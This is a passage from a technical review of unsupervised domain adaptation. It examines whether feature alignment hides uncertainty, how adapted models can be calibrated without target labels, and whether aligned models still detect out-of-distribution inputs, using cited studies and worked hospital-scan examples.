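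It is also unclear which kind of uncertainty they measured. Their text describes total uncertainty, the entropy of the average prediction over the dropout passes. Their formula instead averages the entropies of the separate passes, which leaves out disagreement between passes. This value can't exceed the entropy of the average prediction, so if they used the formula, total uncertainty was at least as high as they reported in both domains.

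The gap is still evidence of incomplete alignment. If the features of the two sets of images had matched exactly with dropout on, the formula's average score would have been the same for both, even if the network had trained on the labels of one set.

Kumar and colleagues also published maps that show how a gap between domains can remain after alignment that looks complete. In the transfer from Webcam to Amazon, the two domains are well mixed in a two-dimensional map of the features. In a similar map of the predicted probabilities, source images form separate groups by class, while many target images lie in the middle and belong to no group. The network computes its probabilities from the features, so if the features had the same distribution in both domains, the probabilities would too. The feature map must therefore have hidden some differences, which can happen whenever many dimensions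 are reduced to two.

They attribute the gap to the classifier's decision boundaries. Dropout in effect samples several boundaries that all separate the source classes, but some of them cut through groups of target images, making predictions for nearby images uncertain. This account is plausible, but it requires more target features than source features to lie near the boundaries, which again means that the two distributions differ.

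Kumar and colleagues then trained the network to close the gap. They matched the two domains' features, predicted probabilities, and maps of which image regions made the classifier more certain. Target uncertainty dropped well below its earlier level, and average accuracy rose to 75%. The gain suggests that some of the new confidence was justified. However, Kumar and colleagues warn that lower uncertainty can also come from parts of an image that don't help identify the object.

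### Equal uncertainty on source and target lenses

Agarwal and colleagues make a cleaner comparison because they used test images that were not used in training. They simulated 100,000 images per domain and kept 20% for testing. They trained five networks with alignment and five without, and reported one selected network of each kind along with the medians. All values are in arcseconds, and the lenses' true radii range from 1 to 3.

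| Network | Source uncertainty | Target uncertainty | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, without alignment | 0.0243 | 0.0253 | 0.0818 |
| Selected, with alignment | 0.0489 | 0.0503 | 0.0425 |
| Median, without alignment | 0.0203 | 0.0205 | 0.0585 |
| Median, with alignment | 0.0628 | 0.0628 | 0.0461 |

(The paper's text gives the selected unaligned network's target uncertainty as 0.0503, but its table has 0.0253, which fits the other results.)

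Alignment roughly doubled the selected network's uncertainty and tripled the median uncertainty in both domains. In the selected aligned network, average uncertainty was 3% higher for the target than for the source. The source and target medians were the same. Average uncertainty would therefore have given almost no indication that the images had become noisy.

The higher uncertainty still helped calibration. The unaligned network was badly overconfident on the noisy target images, while the aligned network was only slightly overconfident because its error was half as large and its predicted uncertainty twice as large. However, the aligned network's uncertainty did not separate noisy images from noiseless ones.

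The error in the table is the average of predicted minus true radius, so overestimates and underestimates cancel out. It measures bias, and the typical error on a single image may be larger. The uncertainty is also purely aleatoric, and an ensemble might have behaved differently. The five unaligned networks differed considerably in how often their predicted ranges contained the true radius on target images, while the five aligned networks gave consistent results. The variation among the unaligned networks may reflect epistemic uncertainty, which a single network's predicted variance would not include, but Agarwal and colleagues did not measure disagreement on individual images.

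Training also failed from some random starts. The aligned network got stuck predicting a mean or variance of zero, and a variance of zero means complete certainty.

### How alignment can raise uncertainty in both domains

Alignment encourages the encoder to discard information that differs between domains, and with less information, the model's uncertainty should rise on all inputs. Noise hides the finest details of a lens, so an encoder that gives noisy and noiseless images the same features may have to discard those details from the noiseless images too. The results of Agarwal and colleagues fit this explanation, though they did not test it directly. On source images, alignment raised the uncertainty and also raised the median error from 0.0164 to 0.0389 arcseconds.

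In *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025) showed what happens when alignment goes too far in networks trained on simulations (the source) to infer hidden quantities from real observations (the target). For each input, the network produces a posterior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the hidden quantity. A wider posterior means more uncertainty. The prior is the distribution of these values in the simulations. A network that learned nothing from the data could do no better than return the prior for every input.

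In one test, the networks had to recover a small image of a digit from a blurred copy, and the target images were blurrier than the simulated ones. The table gives the results for different weights λ on an MMD penalty.

| Weight λ | Distance between features | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 0.089 | 0.169 |
| 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.134 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.323 |
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.325 |

A little alignment lowered the error. With more alignment, the distance vanished because the features had lost their information about the digits, and the error rose to nearly twice its level without alignment. Elsemüller and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the posterior moved back towards the prior as λ increased. If the posterior matches the prior, the model is equally unsure about every input from either domain. It may still be well calibrated, since the prior gives the right probabilities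 for values drawn from it.

Engineers who find matching features and equal uncertainty should therefore also check that the model is still accurate on new source data. The results also depend on the method. In the same test, the error with a domain discriminator stayed between 0.109 and 0.135 over the whole range of λ.

Alignment did more harm when the hidden quantities were distributed differently in the target, the equivalent of label shift. Elsemüller and colleagues trained on MNIST digits and tested on USPS digits, which have narrower margins. The lightest MMD penalty cut the distance between features from 0.249 to 0.026 but raised the error from 0.252 to 0.312. In a simpler test, estimating the averages of two-dimensional data, the aligned networks were also especially badly calibrated under this kind of shift.

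Uncertainty fails to flag the shift here for a general reason. Averaged over the simulations, a well-trained network's posteriors equal the prior. If the target's features have the same distribution as the simulations' features, the target's posteriors must average to the same prior, even if all the true values lie elsewhere. Their widths also have the same distribution as in the simulations, so the estimates are then wrong but the uncertainty is no higher than usual.

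In the simpler test, when the target data were much more spread out than the simulations, the network with a discriminator performed well on simulated data but badly on the target. The discriminator had failed to align the source and target features, which was evident from the measured distance between them. Elsemüller and colleagues recommend checking this distance first, then simulating new data from the inferred values to see whether the new data resemble the observations. The second check detected the failures caused by a changed prior, but in the simpler test it did not detect those caused by a change in the noise.

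### Wider posteriors on noisy lenses

A second study of gravitational lenses suggests that target uncertainty can rise even when the features seem to overlap. In *Domain-Adaptive Neural Posterior Estimation for Strong Gravitational Lens Analysis*, Swierc, Tamargo-Arizmendi and colleagues (2024) also aligned nearly noiseless and noisy images with MMD, but their network produced posteriors for five properties of each lens. They tested it on 1,000 new images per domain. The table gives the spread of the aligned network's errors, with the upper and lower limits averaged where they differ.

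| Property | Spread on source | Spread on target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius (arcseconds) | 0.018 | 0.042 | 2.3 |
| Horizontal position (arcseconds) | 0.030 | 0.076 | 2.5 |
| Vertical position (arcseconds) | 0.030 | 0.079 | 2.6 |
| Eccentricity, first component | 0.018 | 0.069 | 3.9 |
| Eccentricity, second component | 0.018 | 0.074 | 4.2 |

Swierc and colleagues do not report how wide the posteriors were, but they found them well calibrated in both domains, meaning the true values fell inside the predicted ranges about as often as they should. Errors were two to four times as large on the target, so the posteriors were almost certainly wider there to remain well calibrated. Without alignment, the same kind of network was highly overconfident on the target.

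This is close to ideal for a user, because uncertainty rose with the errors. The rise also means that the features kept some trace of the noise, although they overlapped in a two-dimensional map.

The contrast with Agarwal and colleagues' results is smaller than it looks. Their aligned networks had similar median errors on the source and target, 0.0389 and 0.0461 arcseconds, so there was less difference in error for the uncertainty to reflect. However, the two studies used different error measures, networks and simulations.

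### A model trained to match its uncertainties

Nejjar and colleagues deliberately removed the uncertainty gap between temperatures in their battery model. Their main method combines the features with the model's predictions and uncertainties, then aligns the combination with MMD. A variant aligns only the three outputs that determine the uncertainty. Without alignment, the uncertainties at −20 °C and at higher temperatures had clearly different distributions. After alignment with the main method, the distributions were, in the paper's words, "highly comparable".

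Nejjar and colleagues interpret the match as successful calibration. That would be right if the errors had become equal too, but a theorem of theirs gives a reason for doubt. Suppose the features are perfectly aligned but carry less information about the answer in the target than in the source. Call the difference Δ, measured in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. If the answers given the features follow bell curves, then

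lowest possible target error − lowest possible source error ≥ σ² × (e^(2Δ) − 1)

where the errors are mean squared errors and σ² is the variance of the answer given the source input. For Δ = 0.2, the target error must exceed the source error by at least 0.49σ². Any uncertainty computed from the aligned features would have the same distribution in both domains and would miss this extra error.

The method improved accuracy. Averaged over 20 transfers from LG to Panasonic batteries, it explained 77% of the variation in charge, compared with 53% for ordinary MMD. Without alignment, the model did worse than always predicting the average charge. But results ranged from 98% for the easiest transfer to 10% for the hardest, which was from 25 °C to −20 °C. The comparison of uncertainties covered only models trained at −20 °C, so it left out the hardest transfer. When a model explains only 10% of the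 variation, its uncertainty should be much higher on the target than on the source, and making the two match would hide its poor accuracy.

### Differences among target inputs

An uncertainty score can rank target inputs by difficulty even if it can't distinguish them from source inputs. The aligned network of Agarwal and colleagues gave higher uncertainty for very small and very large lenses. They suggest that the image resolution may obscure the small ones and that the large ones may not fit in the image. In the battery model of Nejjar and colleagues, uncertainty was high at the start of a test cycle and fell as the predictions became more accurate.

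Liu and colleagues also plotted the uncertainty of an aligned model. In one collection, cycling recordings overlapped with those of other activities in a map of the data and had moderate to high uncertainty, while sitting recordings formed separate groups and had low uncertainty. They plotted one source–target pair per collection, and the plots don't show whether the uncertain predictions were wrong more often.

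The most direct evidence on individual inputs comes from microscopy. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Selective Adaptation Enables Cross-Platform Predictive Fluorescence Microscopy*, trained networks to predict a cell's fluorescently stained image from an unstained one. The source images were phase-contrast and the target images were brightfield, which have less contrast. They compared adversarially adapting the whole network with adapting only its first three layers, on the theory that early layers handle contrast and texture while later ones recognise structures.

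In Yang and colleagues' comparison, adapting three layers produced predicted staining that had a correlation of 0.84 with the real staining, against 0.75 for adapting the whole network. To measure uncertainty, they trained five networks independently and computed the spread of the networks' predictions at each pixel. The spread was lower with three adapted layers, and images with a lower spread tended to have more accurate predictions. The same was true when they simulated overexposure, uneven lighting and changes in magnification. They therefore propose using the spread to decide how many layers to adapt when no target labels are available.

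Because the five networks were independent, the limit on scores from a single aligned encoder doesn't apply to their disagreement. But Yang and colleagues did not compare target images with source images, so their results don't show that disagreement would reveal a new microscope. The relation between spread and accuracy may also partly reflect the difference between the two forms of adaptation rather than differences among images adapted in the same way. Choosing the adaptation with the least disagreement could select a poor one, since five networks that all predict the same blank image agree perfectly.

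### Why the results differ

| Study | Score | Alignment | Source inputs | Target uncertainty compared with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Entropy with dropout | Discriminator | Probably training images | Much higher |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Predicted variance | MMD | New images | About equal |
| Nejjar and colleagues | Evidential | MMD on features and uncertainties | Not stated | About equal |
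| Swierc and colleagues | Posterior width | MMD | New images | Higher, judging by the errors |
| Liu and colleagues | Evidential | None in this comparison | Not stated | Higher |

Differences in how complete the alignment was probably explain much of the disagreement, and incomplete alignment seems to be common. Liu and colleagues measured the MMD that remained after a standard alignment method and found an average of 0.25 for one of the movement collections and 0.13 for the sleep data. Analysing each recording at several time scales lowered these to 0.18 and 0.09. Estimates of MMD from small samples can be above zero even for identical distributions, so some of the remaining distance may be noise.

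The type of uncertainty score also matters. The unaligned lens network gave nearly equal uncertainties for source and target inputs even though their features did not overlap, so a small gap in predicted variance is weak evidence of good alignment. None of these studies compared several uncertainty scores on the same aligned model.

The choice of source inputs also affects the apparent size of the gap. Kumar and colleagues probably used training images, so their results may overstate how much of the uncertainty came from the change of domain. The two lens studies avoid this problem. One found no gap and the other implies a substantial one, so training images can't be the whole explanation.

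Finally, the difference between group averages can overstate or understate how well uncertainty separates individual inputs. Suppose every scan at hospital A has an uncertainty score of 0.1. At hospital B, 90% of scans also score 0.1 and the other 10% score 1.1. B's average is 0.2, twice A's, but the AUROC for telling B's scans from A's is only 0.55, because most pairs of scans have equal scores. The gap that Kumar and colleagues found could likewise come from a minority of very uncertain images.

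Averages can also be equal when the scores are distributed differently. If every scan at A scores 0.5, and half of B's score 0.2 and half 0.8, the averages are equal and the AUROC is 0.5. But a threshold of 0.6 would flag half of B's scans and none of A's. Agarwal and colleagues reported nearly equal averages, but some of the noisy images may still have had unusually high uncertainty.

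## Can the confidence of an aligned model be trusted on the target?

An aligned classifier is often overconfident on the target, and this is hard to correct without target labels. Its confidence may still be useful if it tends to be lower for wrong predictions than for right ones. Before relying on the model's confidence at B, a hospital should check how well calibrated it is there and how well it separates wrong predictions from right ones.

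### Higher accuracy with worse calibration

In 2020, Wang and colleagues gave the first clear evidence that adaptation can harm calibration. They used Office-Home, a collection of images in 65 classes and four styles (art, clip art, product photographs and ordinary photographs), which gives 12 transfers from one style to another. Adapted networks were more accurate on the target than a network trained only on the source, but had a higher ECE. The same happened on Office-31 and on a transfer from photographs to sketches with 1,000 classes.

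Accuracy and ECE both rise when confidence grows faster than accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 50% of B's scans with an average confidence of 0.65, and adaptation raises its accuracy to 65% and its average confidence to 0.90. The model now makes fewer mistakes, but its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 25 points instead of 15.

However, the network that Wang and colleagues describe as the most accurate, MDD, did not have the worst calibration. MDD reduces the disagreement between two classifiers on the target. Its ECE averaged 22.7% on the six transfers from art and clip art, compared with 28.4% for MCD, an earlier method of the same kind.

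### When adaptation improves calibration

Some studies found the opposite. Alignment made networks that measure gravitational lenses much better calibrated on noisy images. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) reports that alignment improved a range of calibration and uncertainty measures when classifiers trained on simulated spectra were used to identify isotopes in real ones. Alignment therefore helped in both a regression task and a classification task, so the type of task alone doesn't explain why the studies disagree.

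*DA-Cal* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. ECE fell after adaptation in every transfer tested, for example from 18.1% to 10.4% when a network trained on computer-game images was adapted to images of real streets. Most of these networks adapted by training on their own predicted labels, not by matching features.

These results are compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding, because adaptation changes both confidence and accuracy, and calibration depends on which changes more. Alignment brought confidence and accuracy closer together in the lens networks, but confidence seems to have risen more than accuracy in Wang and colleagues' classifiers. One reason may be that methods such as MDD and MCD train the network to give consistent answers on the target, but Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern with a method based on MMD,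 which doesn't train for consistency.

Whether adaptation appears to improve calibration also depends on the measure. In one of Li, Sun and colleagues' transfers, from micrographs of rat tissue to human tissue, adaptation lowered ECE slightly, from 20.7% to 19.8%. But the log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, rose from 0.83 to 1.60. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank, while the model probably became more confident in some of its mistakes.

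### Temperature scaling and confident mistakes

Temperature scaling divides a model's logits by a number T. A T above 1 lowers every confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. Engineers usually choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples the model has not trained on.

Suppose the model gives the following answers for five scans at B, with two possible classes, and that T is 2.

| Scan | Model's answer | Correct? | Confidence before | Confidence after |
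|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pneumonia | Yes | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 2 | Healthy | No | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 3 | Healthy | Yes | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 4 | Pneumonia | Yes | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 5 | Healthy | Yes | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The model is right on four scans out of five. Its average confidence has fallen from 0.92 to 0.80, which matches its accuracy. But dividing all the outputs for a scan by the same number never changes which is largest, so no answer changes. With two classes, the order of the scans by confidence doesn't change either, so the AUROC for finding the error stays at 0.25, which is worse than guessing. A hospital that sent every scan with confidence below 0.85 to a radiologist would have three correct answers checked and would miss the wrong one.

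With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change how scans rank by confidence, but it can't change a predicted class. It is meant to make the stated probabilities right on average.

A T that suits the source can make calibration on the target worse. Wang and colleagues adapted models that predict whether product reviews are positive, and used labelled source reviews to scale the models' confidence. This lowered the average ECE over 12 transfers from 16.7% to 9.2%, but raised it from 11.3% to 17.1% in the transfer from electronics to books.

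### Importance weighting

Importance weighting tries to make A's labelled scans stand in for B's by giving more weight to those that are more common at B. If p_A(x) and p_B(x) are the probabilities of scan x at the two hospitals, then

weight of x = p_B(x) / p_A(x)

For any measure of error, the weighted average over hospital A's scans equals the ordinary average over hospital B's. This requires that a given scan have the same probability of each label at both hospitals, and that every kind of scan at B also occur at A.

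Suppose children make up 10% of A's patients and 50% of B's. The model's confidence is 0.9 on every scan, but it is right on 90% of adults and 60% of children. Its accuracy at A is 87%, so it looks almost calibrated there. Each child's scan gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each adult's scan gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The weighted accuracy is 75%, which is the correct figure for B.

The engineers don't know these probabilities, so they train a classifier to predict which hospital a scan came from. If it is trained on equal numbers of scans from each hospital, the weight is the classifier's probability for B divided by its probability for A. A scan that the classifier assigns to B with probability 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

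Large weights make the estimate unreliable. If only one patient in 1,000 at A is a child, each child's scan gets a weight of 500. A labelled sample of 2,000 scans would contain about two children, and those two would determine half of the estimate. Small errors in the classifier also matter more when weights are large. If no weight exceeds M, Wang and colleagues' bound on the squared error in the weights grows with (M + 1)⁴.

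The paper's method, TransCal, raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1 to shrink the largest ones. With λ = 0.5, a weight of 500 becomes about 22. The true weights average 1 over the source, so TransCal also adjusts the estimated calibration error when the weights in a sample average more or less than 1. It then picks T and λ together to minimize the estimated error, although a low estimate is not necessarily accurate.

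The table gives the ECE of networks adapted with MDD.

| Transfer | No correction | T from source labels | TransCal | T from target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, from art or clip art | 22.7% | 17.5% | 11.6% | 6.1% |
| Office-Home, from either kind of photograph | 23.4% | 19.1% | 15.8% | 5.9% |
| Photographs to sketches | 19.7% | 14.7% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| Simulated to real images | 30.5% | 29.1% | 16.1% | 7.4% |

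TransCal did better than ordinary temperature scaling on all four, but its error was about two to three times as large as with target labels. The errors in the last column are above zero because a single temperature can't correct every level of confidence at once.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that TransCal may fail if the domains remain very different after adaptation or the datasets are small. They also don't know whether it works under label shift. Label shift changes the odds of pneumonia for a given scan, so no weighting of A's scans by appearance would give the right confidence.

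### Estimating target accuracy first

In *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy*, Penso and Goldberger (2024) argue that calibrators built on source data fail because they overestimate accuracy on the target. Even after adaptation, a network is usually more accurate on the source, so a temperature that lowers its confidence to match source accuracy is too small for the target.

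They tested this on nine Office-Home transfers with a conditional domain-adversarial network. Their measure, adaptive ECE, puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin.

| Method | Average temperature | Adaptive ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 31.3% |
| Temperature from source labels | 1.87 | 16.7% |
| TransCal | 1.57 | 22.1% |
| Penso and Goldberger's method | 2.50 | 7.9% |
| Temperature from target labels | 2.86 | 5.2% |

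Importance weighting did not correct the overestimate as it should have. To find out why, Penso and Goldberger sorted the source images of one transfer into five groups by how much they resembled the target. The network was about equally accurate on all five groups, and more accurate on each than on the target. Giving more weight to the target-like images therefore hardly changed the estimated accuracy.

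Their own method uses the target images directly. The network's confidence on B's scans needs no labels, so only the accuracy is missing. The method works as follows:

1. Sort A's labelled validation scans by confidence, split them into equal groups and measure the accuracy of each. With two groups, these might be 99% and 81%, or 90% overall.
2. Estimate the overall accuracy at B without labels. If it is 72%, the ratio of B's accuracy to A's is 0.8.
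3. Multiply each group's accuracy by this ratio, which gives 79% and 65%.
4. Split B's scans into groups in the same way, and choose the temperature that brings their average confidences closest to these figures.

The second step relies on existing techniques. One technique alters the source images in 50 ways, for example by blurring or cropping them, and fits a line relating the network's accuracy on each altered set to that set's distance from the original. The target's distance from the original then gives an estimate of the network's accuracy on the target. A simpler technique sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source predictions above it equals the source accuracy. The share of target predictions above the same threshold is then the estimate of target accuracy.

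On Office-Home, the first technique's accuracy estimates were off by 3.3 percentage points on average and the second's by 5.1. Calibration still worked fairly well despite these errors. Averaged over three kinds of network, adaptive ECE was 8.7% with the first technique and 10.1% with the second, compared with 28.4% without correction and 6.2% with the true accuracy.

The method also assumes that accuracy falls by the same proportion at every level of confidence. That assumption seems to have failed when a standard domain-adversarial network was adapted from product photographs to everyday ones. The method raised adaptive ECE from 15.9% to 18.6%. Even when given the true target accuracy, it lowered the error only to 12.6%, while a temperature fitted to target labels lowered it to 1.2%.

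Penso and Goldberger used Wang and colleagues' code for TransCal but got much worse results. In their tests, TransCal raised the ordinary domain-adversarial network's average adaptive ECE from 24.0% to 29.6%. Much of the disagreement comes from particular transfers. For conditional networks with art as the source, TransCal's error averages 12.4% in Wang and colleagues' tables and 14.3% in Penso and Goldberger's. With product photographs as the source, the averages are 24.3% and 33.6%. In these last transfers, Penso and Goldberger found that TransCal set temperatures between 0.95 and 1.03, which left the network almost uncorrected, while target labels would have given 2.24 to 3.49. Without target labels, a TransCal user would find it hard to tell which case applies.

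Penso (2025) concludes in his thesis, *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, that existing calibration methods for adapted models often fail in practice, especially when the domains are far apart.

### Matching what each confidence level means

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) observe in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that covariate shift doesn't always harm calibration. They prove that a confidence level is equally reliable in both domains exactly when the source inputs and target inputs at that level have the same average probability of each class.

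In their example, an input x belongs to class 1 with probability 1 − 0.5|x|, and the model predicts a probability of 1 − 0.25x². Source inputs cluster around −0.5 and target inputs around 0.5. For both x = −1 and x = 1, the model predicts 0.75, but the true probability is 0.5. The shift makes −1 rarer and 1 more common, but a prediction of 0.75 is 0.25 too high in both domains.

Their method trains an extra output layer on the source labels to estimate the true class probabilities. It then groups inputs by the model's confidence and adds a training penalty for any difference between the average estimates for source and target inputs in the same group. The penalty needs no importance weights, so a few extreme weights can't dominate it.

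Dong and colleagues tested the method on three collections of digit images, with one as the target and the other two as the source. When the target was photographs of house numbers, the method lowered a small network's ECE from 61.9% to 21.5%. TransCal gave 63.7%, and calibration with target labels gave 1.0%. When the target was handwritten MNIST digits, the method lowered ECE from 27.3% to 8.5%. The uncorrected networks had trained only on source labels, so these results don't show how much the penalty would help a network whose features are already aligned.

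The method still assumes that p(y|x) is the same in both domains, and it has to learn it from source labels. If A has no scans of children, the extra layer must extrapolate to predict their labels.

### Calibrating each pixel

A street scene may contain a clear patch of road next to a distant, blurred pedestrian, so one temperature for the whole image is a crude correction. DA-Cal trains a small network that receives the image and the model's raw outputs and produces a separate temperature for each pixel. Since there are no target labels, it judges the temperatures by whether they help the segmentation network learn:

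1. The temperatures turn the model's outputs into class probabilities.
2. A temporary copy of the segmentation network trains on these probabilities for one step.
3. The copy labels images assembled from pieces of source and target images. Source pieces have true labels, and target pieces have the labels the model predicts.
4. The temperature network changes in the direction that would have lowered the copy's loss.

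The table gives ECE for two street-scene transfers and two between electron micrographs, with one adaptation method for each kind of image.

| Transfer | No correction | Temperature from source | Ensemble | DA-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer game to real streets | 10.4% | 7.9% | 6.5% | 4.6% |
| Clear weather to fog, rain, snow and night | 18.9% | 15.7% | 14.6% | 10.6% |
| Fly tissue to mouse tissue | 21.7% | 17.4% | 8.7% | 5.2% |
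| Rat tissue to human tissue | 14.0% | 11.0% | 7.1% | 3.3% |

The method also slightly improved segmentation. Li, Sun and colleagues justify it by arguing that perfectly calibrated probabilities should be as good for training as a single predicted label per pixel. When they replaced the labels with uncorrected probabilities, segmentation quality fell from 68.3 to 61.3 points, which they take as evidence of poor calibration. But their derivation treats the label as a random draw from the true probabilities, whereas a predicted label is always the most probable class, so the drop could have causes other than poor calibration.

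DA-Cal depends on the predicted target labels being mostly right. If the model consistently mistakes wet road for pavement, step 3 favors temperatures that make the copy more likely to repeat the mistake.

### Calibration without any target data

Some methods use no target data. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) filters fine detail out of training images, on the theory that shifts mainly change such detail. When a training step to improve robustness would harm calibration on the source, the method removes the conflicting part of the step. This cut one measure of calibration error by 40% on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. It should help less if the shift changes large shapes or the meaning of the labels.

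Recent reviews treat the problem as unsolved. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) calls calibration under shift largely under-studied. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of object detection, proposes that adaptation formally require a low ECE on the target, as well as finding the objects and telling their classes apart. It also notes that later stages of a detector can't recover an object that an earlier stage failed to propose. Such an object gets no confidence score, so calibrating the scores can't reveal the miss.

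### Perfect alignment disables the corrections

Most of these corrections need the feature distributions to differ between domains, so they don't work when the features have exactly the same distribution at A and B but the same feature value can correspond to different diagnoses in each.

- **TransCal** trains its domain classifier on the features. The classifier can't tell the hospitals apart, so every weight is 1 and the method has no information about how B differs.
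- **Penso and Goldberger's method** with the threshold technique finds the same share of confident predictions at both hospitals, so it estimates the same accuracy for both.
- **Dong and colleagues' penalty** is already zero, because the extra layer uses the same features and its estimates have the same averages at each confidence level.

The earlier perfectly aligned model makes no mistakes at A but is wrong on at least 40% of B's scans, because pneumonia is more common at B. If it is calibrated at A, its confidence is close to 1 everywhere, so its ECE at B is at least about 40%. None of the three corrections would reduce this error. Liu and colleagues argue for measuring uncertainty explicitly because even well-aligned features can lead to overconfident mistakes. But their evidential score also depends on those features, so it can't detect this failure either.

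Alignment is incomplete in practice, which is probably why the corrections often help. They may therefore become less informative as alignment improves, even if the same features still go with different labels.

### Do wrong predictions get higher uncertainty?

A hospital that wants a radiologist to check the doubtful scans needs a good ranking of scans by uncertainty more than exact probabilities. *Unsupervised Visual Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Sahu et al., 2019) reported encouraging early evidence. Its classifier uses a Gaussian process, which gives each class a range of plausible scores instead of a single one. The model is confident when the ranges for the top two classes are far apart and uncertain when they overlap.

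The model was adapted from photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits. Early in training, the ranges overlapped strongly for most images, whether or not the prediction was right. After training, they were far apart for most correct target predictions and close together for most wrong ones. The separation was partly due to the training goal, which penalised overlap on the target without using target labels. However, separating the ranges for wrong predictions would have met that goal equally well.

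This was also an easy transfer, since the adapted model was right on 98.2% of images. It was confident in some of its few mistakes, mostly on oddly written digits that people might also misread. Kim and colleagues showed the result as histograms and didn't report an AUROC.

The evidence from brain scans is more mixed. *UG-FedDA* (2025) adapted classifiers across three collections of scans to distinguish healthy people, people with mild cognitive impairment and people with Alzheimer's disease. The paper reports target accuracy at uncertainty thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4. If uncertainty ranks errors well, accuracy should fall when the looser threshold admits less certain predictions.

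| Task | Target collection | Accuracy at 0.2 | Accuracy at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impairment or Alzheimer's | ADNI | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| Impairment or Alzheimer's | AIBL | 90.0% | 81.3% |
| Impairment or Alzheimer's | OASIS | 93.3% | 83.8% |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | ADNI | 100% | 100% |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | AIBL | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | OASIS | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Healthy or impairment | ADNI | 88.2% | 86.1% |
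| Healthy or impairment | AIBL | 89.2% | 81.7% |
| Healthy or impairment | OASIS | 87.5% | 88.3% |

Accuracy fell as uncertainty rose in only five of the nine cases. It rose in three and stayed the same in one, although the paper describes a steady decline. The clearest declines were between impairment and Alzheimer's disease. Some groups may also be small, since 14 correct answers out of 15 would give 93.3%.

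*Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) tested a segmentation model on datasets unlike its training data, without aligning it to them. The model's uncertainty separated wrong pixels from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.809. On some datasets, the model was uncertain about most pixels, even those it got right. It scored badly there on a measure with a fixed threshold, but its AUROC stayed above 0.7, so its uncertainty still ranked pixels usefully when the overall level was misleading. This result may not carry over to whole images, because neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together. It also doesn't show how alignment would affect the ranking.

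*Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* tested this more directly by measuring how well entropy found misclassified spectra, both for a network trained only on the source and for one aligned with MMD. Such comparisons need care because alignment also changes which predictions are wrong. Suppose an unaligned model makes 100 mistakes at B, 80 of them uncertain and 20 confident, and alignment corrects only the uncertain ones. The AUROC for finding errors would probably fall, since the remaining 20 mistakes are all confident. The aligned model would still be better for patients, because alignment removed 80 mistakes without adding any confident ones.

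## Can an aligned model still detect inputs that belong to neither domain?

An aligned model can detect some inputs from outside both domains, but alignment can hide others. At hospital B, such inputs could be scans from a third hospital, C, or scans of a disease that A's labels do not include, such as tuberculosis.

Perfect alignment stops a score from separating A's scans from B's, but the score may still separate C's scans from both, depending on how C differs. Suppose B's images are darker than A's, and the encoder has learned to ignore brightness. If C's images are darker still, they will probably get features like those of A and B and go unflagged. This may be harmless, because ignoring brightness may also help the model classify them correctly. If C's scanner instead adds a grain that neither A nor B has, alignment hasn't trained the encoder to ignore it, and the score may rise.

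Alignment can conflict with detection when the property that separates the hospitals is also a sign of an unfamiliar disease. If tuberculosis mainly changes the brightness of part of the lung, a model whose encoder discards brightness may fail to detect it.

### Ignoring harmless differences

Some insensitivity to the environment helps detection, because a detector that reacts to every new scanner raises too many false alarms. Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts*, argue that features should not depend on the environment but should keep as much other information as possible. In their example, each input has three variables. The first two are equal in normal inputs, and the third records the environment.

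- An encoder that keeps only the first variable ignores the environment, but it can't tell the normal pair (1, 1) from the abnormal pair (1, 2).
- An encoder that keeps the first two variables can detect the abnormal pair in any environment.
- An encoder that keeps all three may treat a new environment as an anomaly.

One study took six anomaly detection methods and added a penalty on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between features from different environments. The tests included finding tumours in tissue images from five hospitals. The penalty improved every method under shift. However, the study aligned only normal images. Hospital B's unlabelled scans may already include tuberculosis cases, which would then be aligned too.

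### Domain feature collapse

A network can lose information about other domains even without alignment. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves that under ideal conditions, a classifier trained on a single domain keeps no information about the properties that identify that domain. If every training image is an X-ray, for example, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help distinguish pneumonia from healthy lungs.

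The theorem divides each input into class features, which determine the label, and domain features, which are independent of the class features. It assumes that training finds the smallest representation that keeps all the information about the label. If two diagnoses are equally common, a representation that records only the diagnosis needs one bit. Recording an independent property with two equally common values as well would take a second bit, so training that minimises size drops that property.

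Real training doesn't fully compress the features, so Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality to cover partial loss. For a mixture of equal numbers of images from two domains, it says that

H(e) ≥ 1 − I

where e is the error rate in guessing the domain, H(e) is the entropy of that error in bits, and I is the number of bits the features carry about the domain. With half a bit, any detector must be wrong on at least 11% of images. With a tenth of a bit, the minimum is about 32%.

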